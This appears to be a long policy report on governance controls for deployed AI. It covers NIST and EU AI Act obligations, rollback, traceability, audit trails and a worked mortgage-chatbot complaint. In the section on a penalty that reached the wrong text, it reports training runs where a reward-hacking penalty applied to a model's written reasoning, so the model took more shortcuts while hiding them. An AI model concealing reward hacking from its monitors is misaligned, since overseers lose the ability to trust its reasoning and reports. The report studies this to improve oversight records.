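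The framework is too general for an engineer to know from it what to build, and NIST has been writing more specific companions. The most promising are overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies already use. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one technology. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) does this for predictive AI, such as a system that screens job applicants. The outline extends the "baseline configuration", an agreed record of what a system consists of, to models, data pipelines and machine-learning software. NIST also expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their own quality metrics.

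The controls proposed so far include event logging, change control, provenance and fail-safe procedures, but none covers incident response. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that the organisation already has the general SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems. Those include keeping earlier versions of the baseline configuration to support rollback. If the baseline configuration includes AI components, the existing rollback control should cover them. For components the organisation holds itself, this would be a firmer requirement than ETSI's "should".

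But the overlays are still unfinished. NIST planned to release the first two volumes for comment by June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026, the January outline was still the latest document listed. That update mainly changed the project's name, because an executive order of September 29 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to release the overlay for generative AI, which the mortgage bank would need, after the one for predictive AI.

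Other companion documents are at a similar stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned a fuller one for 2026. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring after deployment as "nascent", which may explain why so many standards require monitoring without specifying what to measure.

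Guidance on incident response has moved faster. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. The practices cover ways to block or terminate agents quickly, the retention of evidence, and checks on containment before agents resume work. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some may also suit deployers. More general guidance will take longer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists an update to the agency's standard incident-response guide as future work.

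### Australia's government standard

Australia's technical standard for AI in government marks each of its 148 criteria as either required or recommended. The 90 required criteria include version control, end-to-end auditability, readiness checks before deployment, staged rollout, monitoring and incident handling.

All four criteria on rollout and rollback mechanisms are recommendations, including the one on returning to the last stable version. Regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has broken, is also only recommended. An agency can therefore release a system in stages and meet every requirement without being able to roll it back if the first stage goes badly, which defeats much of the purpose of releasing in stages.

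### The standards side by side

In this table, "absent" means no provision names the control, even if a broader duty might cover it. "Unless excluded" marks Annex A controls that an organisation can leave out if it gives a justification. The ISO/IEC 42001 column does not include the advice in Annex B.

| Control | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Australian standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
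| Data provenance | Required for public training data, otherwise recommended | Required unless excluded | Recommended | Recommended |
| Version records | Required; log of prompt changes recommended | Absent, though technical documentation is required unless excluded | Absent | Required |
| Logging | Required | Required unless excluded | Absent | Required |
| Pre-release testing | Required, for security | Required unless excluded | Recommended | Required |
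| Approval | Absent | In part: deployment plan required unless excluded | Recommended, as a go/no-go decision | In part: readiness checks required |
| Monitoring | Recommended | Required unless excluded | Recommended | Required |
| Containment | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | In part: means of intervention required |
| Rollback | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Root-cause analysis | Absent | Required for breaches of requirements | Absent | In part: corrective action required |
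| Incident plans | Required, with tests | In part: plan for informing users, unless excluded | Recommended | Required |

Testing before release and some form of incident plan appear in every column, but rollback is not required in any. The standards are strictest about work that produces a document, such as a test report or a plan, and much less strict about the ability to fix a broken system.

Some of the entries are also weaker than they look. EN 304 223 requires an operator to log system and user actions but only recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour, so the bank could comply by storing millions of conversations that nobody reads. The standard also requires tests before release but doesn't make anyone responsible for judging the results and rejecting a bad system.

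### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix does not fit the table because its controls are written as instructions and are not graded as required or recommended. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 18 domains. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) pairs each control with advice for companies that develop and distribute models.

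The AI Controls Matrix is far more concrete about recovery than the standards in the table. Its controls call for regular backups, verified restoration from them, and a disaster response plan that the organisation exercises every year. The accompanying advice includes keeping recoverable copies of model weights and practising recovery at least once a quarter. It also describes a "version rollback drill", in which staff redeploy an earlier stable release and record how long the restoration takes. Another exercise tests the documentation by having secondary staff attempt a recovery without the key people. The Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, on which the AI version builds, already had a control for rolling changes back to a known good state.

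The advice on rollback drills is for the company that holds the model weights. The bank would have to adapt the drill by restoring its old prompt, settings and index, and testing them with whichever models its supplier still offers.

The matrix also calls for independent audits at least once a year. Like the others, it binds only organisations that adopt it or have customers who insist on it.

### Merging the lists

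A company that sells AI to banks and governments in several countries may have to satisfy most of these documents at once. Merging them into one list can leave gaps, because matched requirements are not always equivalent. NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its own outcomes to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it matches an outcome on planning periodic reviews of the risk management process, with clear roles, to ISO's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A bank could complete all three ISO tasks without deciding who reviews the process itself, or how often.

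Ian Eisenberg, Lucía Gamboa and Eli Sherman of Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, go further in *The Unified Control Framework* (2025). They connect a list of risks and a set of regulatory requirements to 42 shared controls, so that one control can address several risks and rules. This could save considerable work, since the bank could run one rollback drill and show the same record to every assessor. They tested the framework by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act, which is a limited test. That law is mainly about discrimination in important decisions, so a good fit with it is little evidence about recovery from failures.

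A merged list can easily lose the distinction between required and recommended controls. Restoring a known good state is a recommendation in EN 304 223 but an ordinary control in the Cloud Controls Matrix. If the merged list makes it compulsory, some organisations will do more than their obligations require, which would be reasonable in this case. If the list makes it optional, a supplier whose contract includes the Cloud Controls Matrix could follow the list and still breach that contract.

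Merging controls can also hide who has to act and what each control is for. EN 304 223 makes developers responsible for the audit trail and operators responsible for logging system and user actions. If the merged list only said "keep records", each could assume the other was doing it. Similarly, "test before release" could combine ETSI's security tests with Australia's checks on whether a system does its job. A bank might then mark the control as met after hiring someone to attack its chatbot, without testing how it answers a question about a customer with an irregular income. To avoid this, whoever maintains the merged list has to keep the original wording beside each control, note whom it binds and how firmly, and update the entry whenever a source changes.

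## Baseline controls in law

Laws are mandatory, unlike technical standards, which a company can choose not to adopt. The EU's AI Act has the fullest set of legal controls for deployed AI systems, although most of them will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the legal requirements for a system depend mainly on its industry, its country and the size of the model behind it.

### High-risk systems and who answers for them

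Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because people use it for purposes such as hiring, education or assessing creditworthiness (Annex III).

The mortgage chatbot is a borderline case because its affordability estimates come close to assessing creditworthiness, but loan officers make the decision. The Act lets a provider conclude that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, still requires the provider to document that conclusion before release and register the system in an EU database, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. As with M-25-21, the organisation that would pay for the controls makes the first decision about whether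 they apply.

If the bank accepts that its chatbot is high-risk, it is a provider as well as a deployer, because it put the system into service under its own name. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a company licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the licensed system a high-risk purpose, even though it has changed nothing inside that system.

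The following table divides the main duties between providers and deployers. The provider entries come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The deployer entries come from the European Commission's *Article 26* page and, for the impact assessment, from Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

| Control | Provider | Deployer |
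|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess effects on fundamental rights, if a public body, a private provider of public services, or a user of AI for credit and certain insurance decisions |
| Testing | Test before release, against thresholds set in advance | No separate duty |
| Documentation | Write it before release and keep it for ten years | Follow the provider's instructions |
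| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep logs under its control for at least six months | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can override or stop it | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
| Quality management | Maintain written procedures, including for modifications | No separate duty |
| Monitoring | Collect and review data on performance after sale | Monitor use and tell the provider about risks |
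| Corrective action | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Suspend use of a system that may present a risk |

The bank cannot do all of this without its model supplier. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs, and the Omnibus introduced a fine for breaching this duty. A supplier of a complete AI system must also help a customer that turns it into a high-risk one, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out such use. The bank should check whether its supplier has done so before it builds anything.

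Under the EU AI Act, a bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty and most of the quality management duty. It must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

### How much the duties leave open

The testing duty is stricter than the one in M-25-21. A provider must choose its measures and thresholds before it tests, so it can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. But the provider sets those thresholds itself and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

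The logging requirements are less definite. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A bank with another kind of high-risk system has to work out for itself what to log.

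The retention periods are also poorly matched. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but logs for only six months unless the system's purpose calls for longer. A mortgage can run for decades, so the bank would struggle to defend six months as appropriate. If it deleted its logs after six months and a customer complained in the eighth, it could show how it had designed the chatbot but not what the chatbot had told the customer.

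Rollback is optional. Article 15 lets providers use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but does not require them. Article 20 requires a provider to act immediately when its system does not comply. Restoring an earlier version might be the best correction, but a provider that can only switch the system off also meets this duty.

The Act is stricter about investigating failures. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, working with the deployer if the deployer reported the risk. This makes root-cause analysis a legal requirement, but only for risks to matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights, so a chatbot that gives tedious answers would not trigger it.

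### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. This works as a release gate because the system cannot lawfully go into service without it. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, without an outside body. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system would check that system's compliance itself.

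The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

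Replacing the underlying language model is a harder case. Schnurr considers a recruitment system whose accuracy changes significantly when its vendor moves to a newer general-purpose model. Whether this counts depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. The bank would face the same question each time its supplier retired a model.

This gives providers a reason to write the first assessment broadly. By describing the upgrades it expects and the tests each must pass, the bank could avoid repeating the whole procedure every few months. That seems a good use of the rule if the tests are demanding. But if the bank wrote only that it "may update the model from time to time", it would be approving in advance changes that nobody had examined.

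Another weakness of the Act is that it assesses systems one at a time, even when the danger comes from the connection between them. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores outside the range on which its provider validated it, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

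Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading of the rule. But the ambiguities are real, and the Commission was still writing its guidelines on them in June 2026.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. Its explanatory recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

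The delay formally covers only three sections of the Act: the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. The articles on conformity assessment and monitoring after sale took effect in August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems. Because the rule that makes a system high-risk is delayed, these articles have almost nothing to apply to for now.

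Systems already in use get more time. If the bank launches its chatbot in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until the bank significantly changes the design. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment if at least one unit was lawfully released before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

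The exemption rewards an early launch and makes later improvements more expensive. A language-model chatbot changes so often that the exemption may not last long, but a bank could be tempted to postpone a worthwhile fix to keep it. The bank would also need good records of its changes to show that the design had stayed the same.

Fewer rules apply for now. According to the law firm CMS, the ban on certain practices and the rules on staff AI literacy have been in force since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The main addition in August 2026 was transparency rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bank's chatbot must therefore make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not yet require the bank to log the chatbot's answers or test a new prompt.

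The Act sets a more demanding rule for image generators. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and its provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and correct reported misuse. These providers therefore need preventive and corrective controls a year before the first high-risk duties apply.

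### Standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into specifications engineers can follow. A provider that meets one is presumed to comply once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, and standards bodies have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 on logging. Neither had harmonised status when the Omnibus passed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not carry the presumption of compliance.

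Most providers can assess themselves without harmonised standards, though with less certainty that a regulator will agree. But Article 43 requires providers of biometric systems to use an outside assessor if there is no harmonised standard or equivalent specification from the Commission.

### Rules for the largest models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the bank's supplier. The rules have bound developers since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. According to the Omnibus recitals, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate.

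The code's most demanding chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A signatory defines levels of risk and decides which it will accept. It then evaluates the model, sends a report to the EU's AI Office and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or reduce the risks first. This is close to a true release gate, but the company itself sets the criteria and judges whether the model meets them.

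California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the most requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, so its effect depends largely on what each company commits to in its framework.

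New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

All three sets of rules address disasters, so a supplier could comply fully and still send the bank a new model version that formats monthly payments wrongly.

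### Bank models and medical devices

Two American regulators have been dealing with changing models for longer. For fifteen years, the main guide for banks was the supervisory letter SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes something like a release gate, with validation generally coming before a model's first use. If the business need is urgent, a bank can start using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. Vendor models also need validation, even if the vendor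 keeps the code and data secret.

But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank can now skip this gate. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If the mortgage bank were American, the guidance would cover the statistical model its loan officers use to predict defaults, but not the chatbot that tells customers what they can afford. The bank would have to choose the chatbot's controls itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". In July, the CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in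 the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a much stricter release gate to medical devices. Manufacturers often need its authorisation before they sell a device or significantly change one, which works rather poorly for a model that improves with retraining. In 2022, Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

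Suppose a company sells software that reads breast scans and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. It can submit a plan to the FDA specifying the data, the tests and the accuracy each new version must reach. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company need not apply again to release versions that pass. The authorisation does not cover versions that fail or changes outside the plan. A careful provider could do roughly the same under the AI Act's rule on planned changes, but without a regulator reading the plan before anyone relies on it.

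The method works only for changes that the manufacturer controls and can foresee. A manufacturer would find it difficult to write such a plan for a device built on a hosted language model whose supplier changes the serving software without notice.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has been in force since January 22, 2026, nearly two years ahead of the EU's high-risk rules. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan-screening systems, must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results, protection for users and human supervision. They must also keep documents showing how they met these requirements. Developers of the very largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents.

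The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. It can fine a company for weak safeguards only if the company defies an order to correct them. For a large bank, the order and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

### The American release framework

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on access to the most advanced AI models. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre, its central request is that companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before public release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing.

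Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company presumably cannot enforce such a ban overnight on a public service without closing it to everyone. Both models became available again on July 1.

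According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

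That title states the critics' argument. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with the progressive Center for American Progress, also calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The critics reason that a company that releases a model against the government's wishes can lose the product within days, and both companies have now given way. In their view, the government's consent is therefore a condition of release, regardless of the order's wording.

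The order probably has no such legal force. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit scheme without plausible backing in statute would quickly fail in court. But the administration did not need the order to stop Anthropic, because export controls rest on a statute of their own. Still, two interventions in one month are not yet a settled system.

The critics have the better case on the practical effect. But the companies faced a poor sort of licence, because an applicant for a normal one can read the criteria and find out why it failed. The Cato Institute notes that the government justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence, and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". The developers faced a severe penalty with no published requirements to meet, whereas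 M-25-21 gave agencies written requirements and hardly any penalty for missing them.

Companies that build on these models also have reason to worry. If the bank's chatbot had depended on Fable 5, the bank would have needed a backup model for almost three weeks, one already tested with its prompts and data.

### What the laws share and what they leave out

Most of these regimes call for companies to assess risks in writing, test before release and keep documents showing they did both. Most also call for some monitoring and a process for handling serious incidents, though reporting deadlines differ widely. The American release framework is the exception, because outsiders cannot tell what it requires.

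Few rules require independent approval before release. The FDA requires it, as does the AI Act for some products and biometric systems, but the code of practice and SB 53 leave developers to apply limits they wrote themselves. Rules requiring records that link a particular answer to the exact model, prompt and data behind it are also rare. The AI Act comes closest, with a general duty to log events.

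Almost none of the regimes requires the ability to restore an earlier version. The AI Act probably omits this requirement because it grew out of EU product law, which deals with products such as lifts and machines. The maker of a faulty lift can repair it or take it out of service but cannot restore it to an earlier state, whereas the operator of a chatbot often can. Doing so may be the quickest way to stop the harm while keeping the service running.

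## Traceability of data, models and settings

Traceability means being able to identify which data, model and configuration produced a given output, and who approved them. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot requires knowing what that version consisted of. The mortgage bank has traceability if, for any answer a customer received, it can find out which weights, prompt, settings and documents were in use at that moment and who approved them.

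Software engineers use "traceability" more broadly. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A bank could link every requirement to a test and still not know which prompt a customer got. The paper also distinguishes tracing an action from justifying it. The bank's records may show which manager approved a bad prompt, but someone still has to judge whether the approval was reasonable.

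### Explanations, repeat runs and model cards

Traceability differs from explainability, which concerns why a model gave the answer it did. The bank can know exactly which weights were running without knowing why they produced a reply without a warning. Engineers can also give a convincing explanation of the wrong version's behaviour if nobody has checked which version the customer used.

Reproducibility is the ability to get the same output again. The bank may hold complete records and still fail to reproduce an answer because of rounding differences on busy servers. Even if today's chatbot gives the same bad advice that a customer received in March, that does not establish that today's version was live then.

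Developers also publish documentation such as model cards, which summarise a model's uses, test results and limitations. Ojewale and colleagues describe these as snapshots, usually compiled by hand for a particular release. Model cards can also be published late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, although the company had promised governments to publish this kind of information. Even a card published on time would not have helped with the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, because a card describes the model and those faults were outside it.

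### Three chains of record

Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. The interviewees often mentioned tracking both how people used a system and which code and training data were used to build its model. A complaint arises from someone's use of the system, but its cause may be in the training data, so the two sets of records need shared identifiers.

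For each dataset, the bank should record the source, the date obtained, the licence or permission, the processing and the version. If the customer-service transcripts predate a change in lending policy, the model may have learned the old policy. If a privacy script deleted every sentence that mentioned a customer's earnings, it may also have deleted the advice about irregular incomes. Engineers often save a corrected file under its old name, so the record should include a checksum, or hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does.

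The records for the model start with the supplier's base model, its exact version and where the bank bought access, since a cloud company may add its own filters. They then cover the training run, with its code, dataset version and settings, followed by a checksum of the resulting weights and the evaluation record. The evaluation record should list what the tests covered and which limitations the bank knew about when it approved the model. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging rules, recommends linking these steps with a unique run number. The bank cannot compute a checksum for weights that stay on the supplier's servers, so it must use the supplier's job number and model name instead.

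Settings records cover the system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval index, tools, filters and the share of users who received each combination. Ojewale and colleagues ask organisations to keep only enough detail to tell when a configuration change might explain a change in results, not every low-level setting. That is sensible for storage, but it is hard to know in advance which settings will matter. It seems easier to save the whole configuration, apart from the index, each time it changes than to decide what to leave out.

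The bank also needs to record the settings the model actually used. If the bank's file specifies a temperature of 0.2 but the supplier's new model ignores that setting, the file will show the wrong temperature for every answer from that model.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Records of a training run usually include numbers such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, but they may leave out what information the grading software could access. A Google training run shows why that omission matters.

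Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One thing they look for is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

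- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An engineer who counted only the model's own mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had probably got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. But Google could make the comparison only because it knew which run had shown the grader the reasoning.

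Anthropic has made similar mistakes in training its main models. The safety research organisation Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the reward function, which scores the model's work, received the model's written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

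Redwood suggests inspecting exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding a case. Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the score changes. That test can run automatically on far more samples.

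A training record therefore needs the version of the reward function, the penalties in force and the exact text that each part of the grader received. Training records in the demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues include learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and random seed, but not the grader's input, so as it stands the software would not catch a grader being given the wrong text. Their wider scheme includes records of reward models, but a model's version number would not reveal this error either.

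The bank has no access to any of this for its supplier's model. If it plans to read the chatbot's reasoning to check for unsuitable advice, it should ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in that reasoning, and keep the reply.

### Technical events and human decisions

Organisations often hold much of this information already, but in different places. Ojewale and colleagues mention experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. They propose collecting this information in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of changes and decisions in which later alterations can be detected.

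Small pieces of software called emitters run inside the existing tools and record relevant events. The training software records the start and end of a run, each evaluation and each saved set of weights. The release software records a deployment, a change of settings or a rollback. The server records requests, replies, filter activations and incidents.

The same trail includes three types of human decision. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or a release to more customers. A waiver has a time limit or a restricted scope. An attestation states that something is true, for example that the bank holds a licence for its data. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reasons, the systems covered, any conditions and links to supporting documents.

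Every record in the trail has the same core fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Event number, time and type | Identify what happened and when |
| System and actor | Identify the software involved and who or what acted |
| Model, dataset and deployment numbers | Connect the event to others about the same things |
| Details | Hold everything specific to the event |
| Previous and current hash, optional signature | Let an auditor detect alterations |

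A sector can add its own requirements. For high-risk systems, for instance, the software could require an approval record before a deployment can be recorded as complete.

The core fields do not include the prompt, the retrieval index or the tools, so teams record these under "details", where two teams may describe the same prompt in different ways. The bank should give each prompt, index and tool a number and add compulsory fields for these numbers, or its searches will miss records.

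Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version, which shows that the idea is technically feasible. They have not tested whether it helps anyone investigate a real failure, which they leave to future research. They also acknowledge that a busy system can generate millions of records. *Record-Keeping* proposes a reasonable way to limit the number. For each risk the organisation has identified, developers check whether existing logs would reveal the problem and add new ones only if they are worth the cost.

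### Answering a complaint from five records

Suppose a self-employed customer complains to the bank in June. The chatbot told the customer on March 6 that they could afford a certain mortgage, and they paid for a survey of a flat. The bank's underwriters then refused the loan because the customer's income varied too much. The chatbot had not warned the customer about irregular income.

The bank's audit trail has these five records, shown here without their hashes:

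| | Time and event type | Actor | Identifiers | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 1, 18:00, DatasetRegistered | Index software | Index 301 | Lending policies and product pages, including policy 31, which requires a warning about irregular income |
| 2 | March 2, 16:20, Evaluation | Test software | Model 7, prompt 18, index 301 | 400 questions, five runs each; all passed; salaried applicants only |
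| 3 | March 3, 10:05, Approval | Head of mortgage lending | Model 7, prompt 18 | Up to 10% of app customers until March 17; relies on record 2 |
| 4 | March 4, 08:00, ServingConfigChanged | Release software | Deployment B | Model 7, prompt 18, temperature 0.2, index 301, calculator 5, filter 12; 10% of app customers |
| 5 | March 6, 11:32, InferenceResponseMetadata | Chatbot server | Deployment B, conversation 88213 | Retrieved policies 14 and 31; hash of reply; location of full text |

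The investigator starts with the customer's account and finds record 5, which lists deployment B as the source of the answer. The time alone would not identify the configuration, because most customers were still using prompt 17 on March 6. The investigator then looks for the last change to deployment B before 11:32 that day, which is record 4, and gets the full configuration.

The other records rule out two possible causes. Policy 31 was in the index, and the software retrieved it for this conversation, so a missing document wasn't the cause. The release was within its approved dates and share of customers, so it wasn't live without permission. Record 2 shows that every test question involved a salaried applicant, and record 3 shows that the head of mortgage lending approved the release on that basis.

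The bank can now tell the customer that a trial version of the chatbot left out a warning required by bank policy, and that the bank had not tested this version for people with irregular incomes. It can also find everyone else who used deployment B and check whether they received the same incomplete advice.

The records do not prove that prompt 18 caused the omission. As Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. To find out, the bank would have to compare prompts 17 and 18 on questions like this customer's.

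The investigation also depends on the full text of the conversation. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata rather than raw text where possible, to protect privacy. Their demonstration software stores hashes of the request and the reply, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved conversation is the original, but nobody can recover the words from it. If the bank had kept only the hash, it could not have checked whether the warning was missing. Mortgage advice is important enough to justify keeping full conversations in a separate store, open only to the few people who handle complaints.

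### Minimum traces for agents

An AI agent plans a task, uses tools and acts on the results, often over many steps. If the bank let its chatbot request payslips, fill in forms and submit applications, a record of the final reply would omit most of what had happened.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security research, proposes a minimum trace with six groups of fields. The table compares this trace with the audit trail.

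| Subject | Minimum trace in Qi and colleagues | Audit trail in Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Task number and anonymised user or session | Event number, time, system and actor |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tool software and policy | Model, dataset and deployment; the rest under details |
| Agent's reasoning | Summary of plan, tools chosen and confidence, if available | No set field |
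| Tool use | Each call, with inputs, permission checks, outputs and errors | Tool settings, and links from outputs to later decisions |
| Safety checks | Policy decisions, redactions and violations | Filter activations |
| Human involvement | Alerts, approvals and takeovers | Approvals, waivers and attestations |
| Origin of training data | Absent | Source, licence and version |

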